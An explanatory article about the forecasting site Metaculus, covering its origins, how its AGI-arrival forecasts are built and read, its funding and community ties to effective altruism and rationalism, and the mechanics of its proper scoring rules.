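# Metaculus as a public source of forecasts about artificial intelligence

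## What Metaculus is and how it began

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events and earn a score for accuracy. It opened in 2015 with questions about science and technology, and has since become one of the usual places to look for forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. In mid-2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 people for the arrival of the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival by 26 March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

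A journalist can shorten all that to "AGI in 2030". Whether that is fair depends on what counts as a general AI system, how Metaculus combines 1,900 people's forecasts into one, how accurate such forecasts have been, and who those people are. The date also depends on the question. Metaculus has an easier version, about "weakly general" AI, for which the forecast at the same time was 3 September 2027, more than three years earlier.

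### The founders and their probability map

Anthony Aguirre, Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright launched Metaculus. Aguirre was a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, Laughlin an astrophysicist there (he later moved to Yale), and Wainwright a data scientist and former postdoc. Amateur astronomers were among the first to hear of the site. *Scientific prediction markets* (PAH, 2015), a notice dated 30 December 2015, described Laughlin's new citizen science project to the American Association of Variable Star Observers. It linked to questions about new planets in the solar system, the naming of planets around other stars, and KIC 8462852, a star whose odd dimming nobody could explain.

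In an interview with the physics blog Backreaction (2016), Aguirre gave two motives for starting Metaculus. One came from his work with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had helped to found, which was mainly concerned with how technologies such as AI and genetic engineering would develop. The institute could have hired researchers to make forecasts, but Aguirre preferred to try a public platform, betting that enough participants and data would produce accurate probabilities. His other motive was research funding. He had also co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports speculative physics, and people there had long wondered how to judge the risk and possible reward of a proposal. In his own field, for example, he thought the search for traces of collisions between "bubble" universes was worth a few years of a graduate student's time, but not a dedicated satellite.

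Aguirre (2016) set out the larger ambition in an essay from the same winter, *Predicting the Future (of Life)*. He complained of experts who call a catastrophe unlikely but won't say whether they mean 10% or 0.0001%. Without a number, nobody can work out how much effort the risk deserves. He proposed splitting a large question into small ones. For nuclear war, one could ask whether ethnic Russians in Estonia will hold significant protests within five years, whether NATO would then send more forces, whether demonstrators would die, and whether the violence would escalate into a military conflict. Multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives the probability of one route to war. Many such chains would make up a rough "probability map" of possible futures. The site's name comes from the same idea. According to the Metaculus FAQ, the Mentaculus is a fictional probability map of the universe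 in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

Drawing the map would take a large crowd and a way to identify the good forecasters in it. Aguirre took encouragement from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting programme run by a US intelligence research agency. Its data indicated that forecasting is a skill that persists and can be improved with training.

In the first version of the site, every question was yes-or-no, participants chose a probability between 1% and 99%, and the combined forecast was a simple median. Aguirre told Backreaction that he hoped for something "like a Wikipedia or Quora for predictions", where people would earn the right to make claims about the future by having been right before. He would also be happy, though less so, with a narrower niche, such as high-impact technologies like AI. The site became famous for something close to that, and Metaculus's *Less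 Noise, More Truth* lists the arrival date of AGI among its most-cited questions.

As early as 2017, Aguirre called Metaculus's track record "pretty good" and said the site had real predictive power, in a comment for Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* The site was then less than two years old, so he could have based this judgment only on its short-range questions.

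### From proposal to resolution

One of Metaculus' early questions was *Will "Planet Nine" be discovered in 2016?*, about a hypothetical large planet far beyond Neptune. Under the current rules in Metaculus' FAQ, any logged-in user can draft a question like this and submit it. Moderators appointed by Metaculus choose among the submissions and edit them. Much of the work goes into the resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine how and when the question ends. For Planet Nine, the criteria would have to specify whether a stronger statistical argument from the orbits of other bodies counts as a discovery, or whether someone needs to see the planet through a telescope.

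The edited question then appears as "upcoming", and moderators can still change it. Once the question opens, Metaculus strongly discourages changes, because people have already entered forecasts on the old wording. Forecasters set a slider to a probability and can revise it as often as they like until the question closes. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction, which combines everyone's forecasts, for a while after the question opens so that the first few entries don't anchor the rest.

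Outdated forecasts are a problem on any question that stays open for long. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster confirms or updates it. That works well for a one-year question. But *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020 and is scheduled to close on 24 December 2199, so a forecast can stand for nearly eighteen years without being confirmed or updated. The default therefore removes few outdated forecasts from this question, and the Community Prediction's weighting, which favours recent forecasts, does most to limit their influence.

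After a question closes, only Metaculus administrators can resolve it. They resolved the Planet Nine question as No. Its 160 forecasters had given a median probability of 38%. This one result is little evidence of their accuracy, because events with a 38% chance don't happen 62% of the time.

Some questions never get an answer, and forecasts on them are not scored. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. They did this with a question on whether at least 100 Russian soldiers would enter Kyiv in 2022, because soldiers probably did enter in those numbers but there was no clear evidence. Since April 2023, administrators have also been able to annul a question when the facts are clear but the question is flawed. Metaculus gives the example of a question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", which did not clearly define the word even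 though researchers use it in several ways.

The fusion case is a warning for AI questions, because "general AI" is a much looser term than "ignition". Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and administrators follow the written text where they can. They could therefore resolve the general AI question when many people would deny that AGI had arrived, or leave it open long after most people thought it had.

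### How to read a forecast

The binary, or yes-or-no, question is still the most basic type. Metaculus once had a question on whether, by 2021, a court case would test if an AI could be the sole partner in a US limited liability company. The Community Prediction was 12%, and the answer was No. Each of the 100 forecasters had entered a single probability, and the middle half of these fell between 5% and 20%, a range that shows how much the forecasters disagreed.

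Numerical questions work differently, because each forecaster spreads probability over many possible values. In 2026 Metaculus asked how full Italy's natural gas storage would be on 15 May. The combined forecast was 54.7%, with a range of 53% to 56%, and the true figure was 54.26%. Here the range describes uncertainty about the quantity itself, with a 25% chance of a value below 53% and a 25% chance of one above 56%. If a crowd judges its uncertainty well, the answer should fall inside such a range about half the time.

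A date question is a numerical question with a calendar for its scale. Each forecaster shapes a curve over a span of dates, and the area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them. Metaculus combines the curves and reports the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened (the median) and the dates for 25% and 75% (the quartiles). In the mid-2026 forecast for general AI, these cut the future into four stretches of equal probability:

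- before 26 March 2028
- from then until 8 November 2030
- from then until October 2036
- after October 2036, or never

The second stretch lasts about two years and seven months and the third almost six years, so the probability averages just under 10 percentage points a year before the median and a little over 4 points a year after it. No single year, including 2030, comes near a majority. The median means that AGI is about as likely to arrive before November 2030 as it is to arrive later or not at all. "Expect AGI in 2030" therefore overstates the forecast, even for a reader who fully trusts it.

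Many date questions have an open upper bound, which lets forecasters put some probability on the event happening after the last date shown or never happening. One such question had a range ending on 29 March 2022, and it resolved as later than that date because no SpaceX Super Heavy booster had flown by then. The range on the general AI question runs to the end of 2199, and in early 2025 the community put a 1.7% probability beyond it. Forecasters who think AGI is impossible can only express that view by putting probability beyond the end of the range.

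### Neither a market nor a survey

PAH's notice to the astronomers called the new site a prediction market, and people still confuse Metaculus with one. On a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. A trader with more money can move the price further. Forecasters on Metaculus state a probability directly and lose no money if they are careless. The Community Prediction uses only each person's latest forecast. Some tournaments offer prizes, but otherwise the incentives are rankings, medals and, as Metaculus puts it, "a desire to be right".

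Unlike an opinion poll, a Metaculus question should eventually have a factual answer to check forecasts against. If Gallup asks people how worried they are about the environment, no later event can prove them wrong. Polls have the advantage that a good pollster picks a sample to represent some population, while Metaculus accepts forecasts from anyone who chooses to take part.

Metaculus most closely resembles an expert survey. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes one in which AI researchers forecast when 32 milestones would be reached. For each milestone, they gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and the probability of success by 2026 and by 2036. These answers look much like a Metaculus date forecast, but survey organisers choose whom to ask, and the answers stay fixed until someone runs another survey. Surveys also don't have to be scored. Asterisk's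 author scored this one years later and found the process partly subjective. Lehmann's *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2025) describes a similar contrast in economics, where firms collect a single-figure exchange-rate forecast from each economist every quarter. On Metaculus, anyone can join without proving their expertise, change their forecast on any day, and expect a score at the end.

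### Growth and change of form

In an undated blog post called *Metaculus*, Laughlin reported that the site had logged roughly half a million predictions from more than 10,000 users on nearly 7,000 questions. In September 2022, the site announced that it had passed one million predictions on over 6,000 questions (Metaculus, 2022). The two question counts don't quite match, probably because they measure different things. By 2025, according to Lehmann, the site had over 2 million forecasts and over 10,000 submitted questions, more than half of which had been resolved.

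These totals include revisions, so they are a weaker guide to the number of forecasters than they seem. In one series of exchange-rate questions that Lehmann studied, 61 people made 2,453 predictions in six months, about 40 each. Contests also bring in many people at once. Early in 2025 Metaculus reported over 17,000 registrations for a contest with the investment firm Bridgewater, more than ten times the previous year's count. The number of people forecasting the AGI date has grown far more slowly, from about 1,500 in early 2025 to about 1,900 in mid-2026.

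In 2022, under its chief executive Gaia Dempsey, Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to stated public purposes. Metaculus named three, on which it must report every year: helping forecasting communities grow and learn, informing the decisions of people who serve the public good, and widening public access to forecasts. It also chose AI as one of four focus areas, along with biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change, and began hiring a team for AI forecasting. That year, in response to the uncertainty around the war in Ukraine, it recruited more than 30 candidates for a team of Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their forecasting records and pays for work on some projects. In the summer, it secured a large grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy to expand its work.

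Deger Turan became chief executive in 2024. That year Metaculus rewrote the site's software and released the code under an open-source licence, so anyone can read it, copy it or use it to run their own forecasting site.

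## Ties to the rationalist and effective altruist communities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They fund work on global health and animal welfare, and many consider a catastrophe caused by advanced AI one of the world's most pressing risks. The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong, where people discuss how to reason better, often by attaching probabilities to their beliefs. Many of its writers worried about AI long before the subject became mainstream.

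The rationalist and effective altruist communities have supplied Metaculus with some of its leaders, most of its known grant money, many of its AI questions and part of its audience. Anyone who distrusts these communities' views on AI therefore has a reason to distrust the site's forecasts of when AGI will arrive, though the strength of that reason depends on what each tie can influence.

### People

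Aguirre is the most obvious link. He co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and he now runs the institute. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Two years later Aguirre published a long essay arguing that humanity should not build AGI or superintelligence and proposing international rules to prevent it.

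Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, campaigns on a subject that the site forecasts, and he wrote one of its AGI questions. The two organisations also worked together on a workshop that produced forecasts about AI risk and policy in May 2023. But Aguirre doesn't run Metaculus. Turan, the current chief executive, previously led the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit concerned with how AI can serve people's goals. If Aguirre forecasts on a question, he is one of hundreds or thousands of forecasters included in the Community Prediction.

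Not everyone from these circles shares Aguirre's politics. Tamay Besiroglu was leading Metaculus full-time by 2020, according to *April 2020* (2020), a grant report from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund for projects meant to improve the distant future. He later co-founded Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and then Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate as much work as it can, which is close to the opposite of what Aguirre campaigns for.

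The community is small, and some people hold several roles in it. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to Metaculus in 2019 and 2020, also worked on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the effective altruist movement's main discussion site. In 2021 Michael Aird assessed a grant application from Metaculus for another EA fund while collaborating with Metaculus on a tournament. He disclosed this and left the vote to his colleagues. Metaculus has also looked for staff in the community, and the EA Forum's topic page on Metaculus lists job advertisements from 2020, 2022 and 2025.

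### Money

When Metaculus applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in early 2019, it had about 10,000 registered users and nobody working on it full-time. In its application, quoted by the fund in *April 2019* (2019), Metaculus said its short-term goal was to serve science, technology and "(especially) EA-related communities" that already wanted accurate predictions. It asked for $150,000, partly to link questions into a network through which new information could spread, much like Aguirre's probability map. Habryka recommended less than half of that. He worried about the lack of a full-time leader and competition from the Good Judgment Project, which had more people and money. A year later, with Besiroglu in place, he was much happier with the site and recommended a second grant.

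The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the effective altruism movement, then made two grants to Metaculus, according to *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021). The grants covered the equivalent of about three full-time salaries, spread over six people, along with prizes and an annual survey of the site's impact.

Open Philanthropy then began funding Metaculus on a larger scale. This foundation gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and has long been the largest funder of EA causes. The first large grant was meant to provide better planning tools for Open Philanthropy, its grantees and others in areas such as "mitigating extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens", according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022). Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform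 Development (2023)* (2023) and Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) give similar reasons for later grants. A smaller award, described in Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments*, paid for contests between language models and human forecasters.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $70,000 | Expanding the site and its community |
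| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | AI forecasting tournament |
| April 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | $65,000 | Making the site useful to EA and other organisations |
| 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $308,043 | Staff, tournaments, a question author, prizes |
| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,500,000 | Platform and services |
| October 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $20,000 | Long-range forecasts with Our World in Data |
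| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 | Platform |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,750,000 | Platform |
| 2024 or later | Open Philanthropy | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing AI with humans |

These awards total about $12.3 million, and Open Philanthropy gave 96% of it. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave the least, three weeks before the exchange went bankrupt.

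Metaculus also offers paid services, including running tournaments, setting up private versions of the site and hiring out its Pro Forecasters. Its partners in 2024 included the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Bridgewater and Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. There seem to be no public figures for its income from these services. Metaculus had 25 employees in 2023, so that year's $3 million in grant money came to $120,000 per employee, which could have covered much of the payroll.

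That support is now less certain. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, and in February 2026 it added a notice to its *Request for Proposals* saying that it was winding down its forecasting fund. The fund closed on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes "key forecasting grants" through other programmes, such as Navigating Transformative AI. If Metaculus's next large grant comes from that programme's AI budget, the site could shift further towards AI.

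Some effective altruists want the movement to stop funding forecasting. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), an EA Forum post by a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold, estimated that the movement had spent close to $100 million on forecasting and said this had led to few better decisions. It attributed the spending to forecasting being fun and having become "a feature of EA/rationalist culture". In an earlier discussion, under *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program*, a commenter who had once been "somewhat addicted" to Metaculus wanted forecasting organisations to try to earn money, because paying customers would suggest that the forecasts were useful.

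### Commissioned questions

AI became a major subject on Metaculus partly because other organisations asked for AI questions. An early example was a tournament that Metaculus held in 2018 and 2019 with the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on AI. The tournament had 100 questions and drew about 2,700 predictions, or about 27 per question. That total includes revisions, so a typical question must have had few forecasters.

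The next batch of questions had closer ties to people who worried about AI. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $27,000 towards a private platform where AI safety and policy researchers could put questions to skilled forecasters, and Metaculus helped set up a private version of its site for AI. From late 2019 into 2020, top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered questions on a separate AI subdomain.

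Much of the effort on the subdomain went into definitions. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber worked with its users to write an "AI Forecasting Dictionary", so that question writers could use a term without redefining it each time. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on threats to humanity's survival, funded the dictionary. *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, a series of posts by Goldhaber and a co-author writing as Terraform, added a council of researchers with technical expertise in AI, which would allow questions that only an expert could resolve. The series also included a database of 76 AI questions with detailed resolution criteria.

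Open Philanthropy commissioned the largest of these projects, the Forecasting AI Progress tournament, under its 2019 contract with Metaculus. It paid a second forecasting company, Hypermind, another $121,124 to collaborate, according to the copy of its announcement in Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*. The announcement named four themes:

- hardware and supercomputing
- performance on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems
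- research trends
- economic and financial impact

Metaculus's part had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Between 25 and 100 people forecast on a typical question, and the best forecasters could win prize money. A funder worried about extreme risks had paid for questions about supercomputer rankings and the number of new machine-learning papers, though catastrophe was not one of the themes.

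The two AGI questions also date from this period. The weakly general AI question opened in January 2020, while the subdomain was running, and the general AI question followed in August. By July 2021, Charles Dillon had collected 259 AI questions for *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, 90 of which came only from the subdomain. A year later the whole site had more than 6,000 questions, so AI was still a small share of the questions, though a larger share of what funders paid for.

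EA money also affected the choice of questions. The smaller of the Infrastructure Fund's two grants included about $53,500 for an "EA Question Author" to work at Metaculus for a year. Daniel and colleagues expected this person to help choose tournament subjects, write questions relevant to EA, and keep in touch with EA organisations. The larger grant was to support about ten tournaments, with biosecurity, animal welfare, AI, climate change and global poverty as possible topics. Apart from climate change, these are roughly the movement's own priorities. Forecasters also had questions about how much money effective altruism would have in 2025 and 2030.

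In December 2023 Metaculus opened a tournament on Chinese AI chips to support the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In March 2024 it opened a series called The Future of AI, based on research questions by Arb, a research consultancy. In June 2025 it invited forecasts related to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply.

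### Audience

Metaculus runs a yearly prediction contest with Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's successor to Slate Star Codex and one of the most popular rationalist blogs. The blog's readers suggested all the questions for the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which covered American politics, AI, international affairs and culture. Entrants had until 17 January to submit forecasts, and Metaculus used a snapshot taken that night to divide $10,000 in prizes. Updates made later in the year counted only toward the site's ordinary leaderboards. The contest gives blog readers a reason to open an account, and some of them presumably go on to forecast on the AGI questions.

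Metaculus also posts directly on the communities' forums. The EA Forum's topic page lists more than 130 posts about the site since 2020. One account, which announces Metaculus's contests, new features and job openings, wrote over 50 of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 1 December, gives the latest comparison between Metaculus's Pro Forecasters and AI systems.

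Some forecasters belong to several of these groups. Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety, a small forecasting team well known in EA. Sempere estimated the value of Metaculus questions in a 2021 post for the EA Forum. Lifland organised a prize in 2022 for people who explained their forecasts on selected Metaculus questions, and later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Yagudin co-founded Arb. Two of Metaculus's AI projects drew on work by members of Samotsvety.

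Forecasters have also donated $21,966 of their prize winnings to EA-aligned organisations between January 2023 and August 2025, according to FSO's *Metaculus Community Giving Report*. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported Metaculus when it was small, came first in the list of charities. But only about 155 of the site's many thousands of users gave, an average of $142 each, and the total does not show how other prize winners spent their money.

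Metaculus has also tried to reach people outside these communities. It has run tournaments in Spanish and Portuguese, and in its autumn 2026 cup the crowd is competing against the Spanish data journalist Kiko Llaneras as a guest forecaster. The Bridgewater contest brought in many people who may never have heard of LessWrong. These efforts don't show how much of the AGI crowd comes from each source, since someone who joins to forecast the economy can skip the AI questions.

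### Do the ties bias the numbers?

These ties have influenced which questions Metaculus asks, and the funders were open about wanting that. Habryka praised the Metaculus team that selects questions as "much better at producing forecasts that I care about", and guessed that others who work on global catastrophic risks would agree. Salaries for question writers and payments for tournaments also influence the choice of questions.

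A slanted choice of questions can mislead even if every forecast is honest. If a site has twenty questions about ways AI could cause harm and two about ways its progress could stall, a visitor who browses the list will think more about harm, whatever the probabilities are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a similar case, a survey by AI Digest. About half of the survey's questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research and development, because the survey was meant to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, though the answers could still show that worldview to be wrong.

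Supporters of Metaculus have also criticized its selection of questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complained that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a few topics of wide appeal, and that people who rely on them often run into problems with the detailed rules for how questions resolve. He argued that AI forecasters, which can answer any question on request, now offer a way around both problems.

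It is much harder to show that funders influence the answers. Metaculus scores forecasters on what happens, so someone who believes an event has a 30% chance but enters 50% to please Open Philanthropy should expect a worse score. They would also have little to gain, since most forecasters never receive any of the grant money. In *Predictions as Public Works Project*, a 2024 post about Metaculus's plans, Chevalier wrote that its forecasts should be calibrated, accurate and "robust to manipulation".

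Open Philanthropy also had a practical reason to want accurate forecasts, because it planned to use them in its own decisions. A date that was ten years too early could lead it to spend money on the wrong things. Its other grants don't suggest that it rewards alarming answers. In a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI far lower than AI specialists did. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) nevertheless records $10.08 million for the institute, nearly as much as Metaculus had received in six years. The timing also doesn't fit the simple idea that the grants bought earlier dates. In April 2022, a month before Open Philanthropy's first large grant, a post on the EA Forum was already discussing how the forecast date for AGI had moved six years earlier.

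The reply from scoring has two weaknesses, both worst for AGI. One is that forecasters may have to wait a long time for their scores. A forecaster on a question about next month's inflation soon gets a score, but nobody will get a final score on the general AI question until it resolves. Until then, the only sign that a forecaster's judgment can be trusted is a good record on other questions, which may call for different skills. The AI questions that have resolved provide only weak evidence that forecasters generally expect too much or too little progress. Dillon found slight signs that the crowd had expected too much, while the forecasts in Open Philanthropy's tournament showed no overall lean in either direction.

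The other weakness is that a score rewards people for reporting what they believe, and the communities may have influenced those beliefs. Someone who has read LessWrong for ten years may sincerely expect AGI by 2030. If such people are more likely than others to answer the AGI question, the median will be earlier than it would be with a broader crowd, even if nobody has misreported their beliefs and no funder has asked them to. They may be right, since they have followed the subject for longer than most.

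Forecasters from these communities may also have a personal stake in AI timelines. In a reply to the 2026 post against forecasting, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that forecasts of AI timelines have had major effects on people's career choices. The post's author answered that people with jobs in forecasting should expect to overrate its usefulness. The same caution applies to someone who changed careers because AGI seemed close and now forecasts when it will arrive.

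The most direct test would compare forecasts on the same AGI question from people inside and outside these communities. That would require knowing who belongs to which group, but many Metaculus forecasters appear only under a pseudonym.

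## How forecasts are scored

Metaculus's scoring penalises people who misreport their beliefs, but the most obvious scoring method would often reward them. Under that method, a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, so 80% on an event that occurs earns 0.8. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, which has a chance of about 17%. Someone who enters 17% gets 0.83 on five rolls out of six and 0.17 on the other, for an average of 0.72. Someone who enters 5% averages 0.80, and an entry of 0% would do better still. Forecasters scored this way would soon enter mostly 0% or 100%, whatever they believed.

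### Proper scoring rules

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Noarov (2025) credits the definition to the statistician I. J. Good, who gave it in 1952. Noarov's example is a company that pays an expert for rain forecasts. The expert believes the chance of rain is q but can report any probability p. The rule is strictly proper if only p = q maximises the expected payment, and weakly proper if p = q maximises it but another report can do equally well.

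Metaculus builds its scores on the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who was certain and right gets zero, and everyone else gets a negative number. Someone who believes q and reports p has an expected score of

q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The slope of the expected score with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. It is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster reports q. For the die, an entry of 17% averages −0.45, while 5% averages −0.54 and 30% averages −0.50.

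The Brier score is also proper. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The Brier and log scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. A mistaken 99% and a mistaken 99.9% get almost the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus prefers the log score for this reason, since it wants good forecasts of rare but consequential events.

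For date and number questions, the log score uses only the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole curve. On a date question, it takes the Brier score of the forecast that the event will happen before each possible cut-off date, then adds up these scores across the range. As with the Brier score, a lower CRPS is better.

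Suppose AGI arrives in 2040, and two forecasters gave that date the same probability density. The first put most of the remaining probability on the years just before and after, and the second put it around 2028. Their log scores are the same because the log score gives no credit for probability placed near the correct date, but the first forecaster has the better CRPS. *Scoring Rules*, an Alignment Forum post, makes the same comparison with the number of goals in a soccer match. Metaculus surveyed its users about switching to a score that takes account of distance, found opinion fairly evenly split, and kept the log score.

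Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score on a question by reporting their true beliefs, but they may still improve their average by choosing which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. Answering would worsen her average in expectation.

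Proper scoring rules differ in how much effort they encourage. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, imagined an expert who must forecast whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. The expert can flip the coin as many times as they like today, at a fixed cost per flip. Every proper rule rewards an honest report of the resulting estimate, but some give the expert more reason to keep flipping.

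### Metaculus points

Until November 2023, Metaculus ranked people mainly by points. It wanted a proper score that would reward the whole crowd for being right and give a larger reward to someone who was right when everyone else was wrong. It also wanted one wild forecast to have little effect on anyone else's score.

Points had two parts. One used a log score to compare the forecast with 50%, and the other treated the forecast as a bet against each of the other forecasters. Both parts grew with the number of forecasters on a question, but the bet grew faster. In the final version of the formula, the log score was multiplied by 60 and the bet by 30 on a question with 30 forecasters, and both were multiplied by 90 on a question with 210.

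In 2021 the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that many questions gave forecasters points whatever the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* took up their complaint, saying that a person who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would beat someone who spent an hour researching one. A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave figures for a question on which the crowd stood at 45%. Copying the crowd scored 1 point if the event happened and 29 if it didn't, while forecasting 50% scored 13 points if it happened and 18 if it didn't. A wrong forecast at 99% or 1% lost about 350 points. These figures support the complaint that people with nothing to add could gain points, but they also reflect a proper scoring rule, under which honest reporting was the best policy on any single question.

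Aguirre (2021) defended the system in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule*, arguing that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more predictions, so it should reward participation a little and accuracy much more. Someone who only wanted points would do best to copy the existing forecast, which leaves it unchanged.

Copying the crowd's forecast does some damage, though less than guessing at random. If a hundred people copy a forecast of 36% and then forget about it, their entries pull the combined forecast toward 36% even after news arrives. Sempere and Lawsen called such forecasts "sticky". One of them, who was among the site's top 50, thought a newcomer who copied the crowd without thinking could reach the top 100 within months. They also found that at least one of the ten highest-ranked forecasters had done worse per question than the Community Prediction.

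Another complaint is that tournaments with prizes discourage forecasters from explaining their reasoning, because doing so helps their rivals. Most of the top ten left comments on 12% or fewer of the questions they forecast. The organisers of the Forecasting AI Progress tournament had to require at least three comments from each participant after a first round with few comments.

### Baseline, peer and spot scores

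In November 2023 Metaculus replaced points with two simpler scores. The baseline score compares a forecaster with chance, and the peer score compares them with the other forecasters on the question. Metaculus thanked Sempere, a critic, for first suggesting what became the peer score.

For a yes-or-no question, the baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 50% scores 0, certainty would score 100, and each halving of p lowers the score by 100 points. Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so scores range from −897 to +99.9.

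A forecaster's peer score is their log score minus the average log score of the other forecasters, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people enter 70%, 50% and 20%, and the event happens. The first person's log score is ln 0.7, or −0.357. The other two score −0.693 and −1.609, an average of −1.151. The difference is 0.795, so the first person's peer score is +79. The table gives all three people's scores for both outcomes.

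| Forecast | Baseline, event happens | Peer, event happens | Baseline, event doesn't happen | Peer, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +49 | +79 | −74 | −75 |
| 50% | 0 | +29 | 0 | +2 |
| 20% | −132 | −108 | +68 | +73 |

Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. But a forecaster whose prediction is in the middle of the others gains whichever way the event turns out, so the old complaint about copying still partly applies. The Community Prediction usually has a positive peer score because it beats most of the people who contribute to it. When a reader asked whether copying it would earn endless baseline points, Metaculus agreed that it would earn a high score and said it would step in if this became a problem. Copying is also limited because nobody can see the Community Prediction for an initial period, usually two or three days.

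For its leaderboards, Metaculus adds up baseline scores, which favours people who answer many questions, but averages peer scores. When it first tried a plain average, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It now treats anyone with less than the equivalent of 30 full questions as if they had 30, with zeros for the missing ones.

Tournaments have used peer scores since March 2024. Metaculus adds up each person's scores, squares the total if it is positive, and divides the prize money in proportion to the squares. It considers this method essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, though it acknowledged in an earlier version of its FAQ that people with totals near zero could gain a tiny amount by exaggerating. According to Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament*, hard questions are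 worth as much effort as easy ones because a forecaster only has to beat the others.

A spot score uses the same formulas but counts only the forecast in place at one chosen moment. By default, that is when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction.

### Averaging over time

Except for spot scores, Metaculus scores a forecast at every moment it stands and averages the results over the question's lifetime. Its FAQ gives the example of a five-day question that resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, enters 40% on the second and 70% on the third, keeps it at 70% on the fourth, and enters 80% on the fifth. The daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

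A day without a forecast counts as zero, so anyone who expects a positive score benefits from starting early. An old forecast continues to be scored until the forecaster changes or withdraws it, so updating promptly also helps. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that someone could correctly judge an event to have a 50% chance, fail to come back when news made it nearly certain, and lose points for every remaining day. Metaculus accepts that this scoring method makes it harder to identify people with superior judgment, but it wants forecasts to be up to date.

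When a question resolves early, Metaculus counts the score as zero for the time left until the scheduled closing date. Without these zeros, forecasters could raise their expected scores by entering forecasts they don't believe. In an example from the Metaculus FAQ, Alex has a 20% chance of being fired at this week's performance review and otherwise a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If Metaculus averaged scores only over the time before resolution, Alex's expected score would be +36 for forecasting honestly but +68 for entering 99% this week, because the question can resolve early only if Alex is fired. With the zeros, the expected score is +56 for forecasting honestly and +48 for entering 99%.

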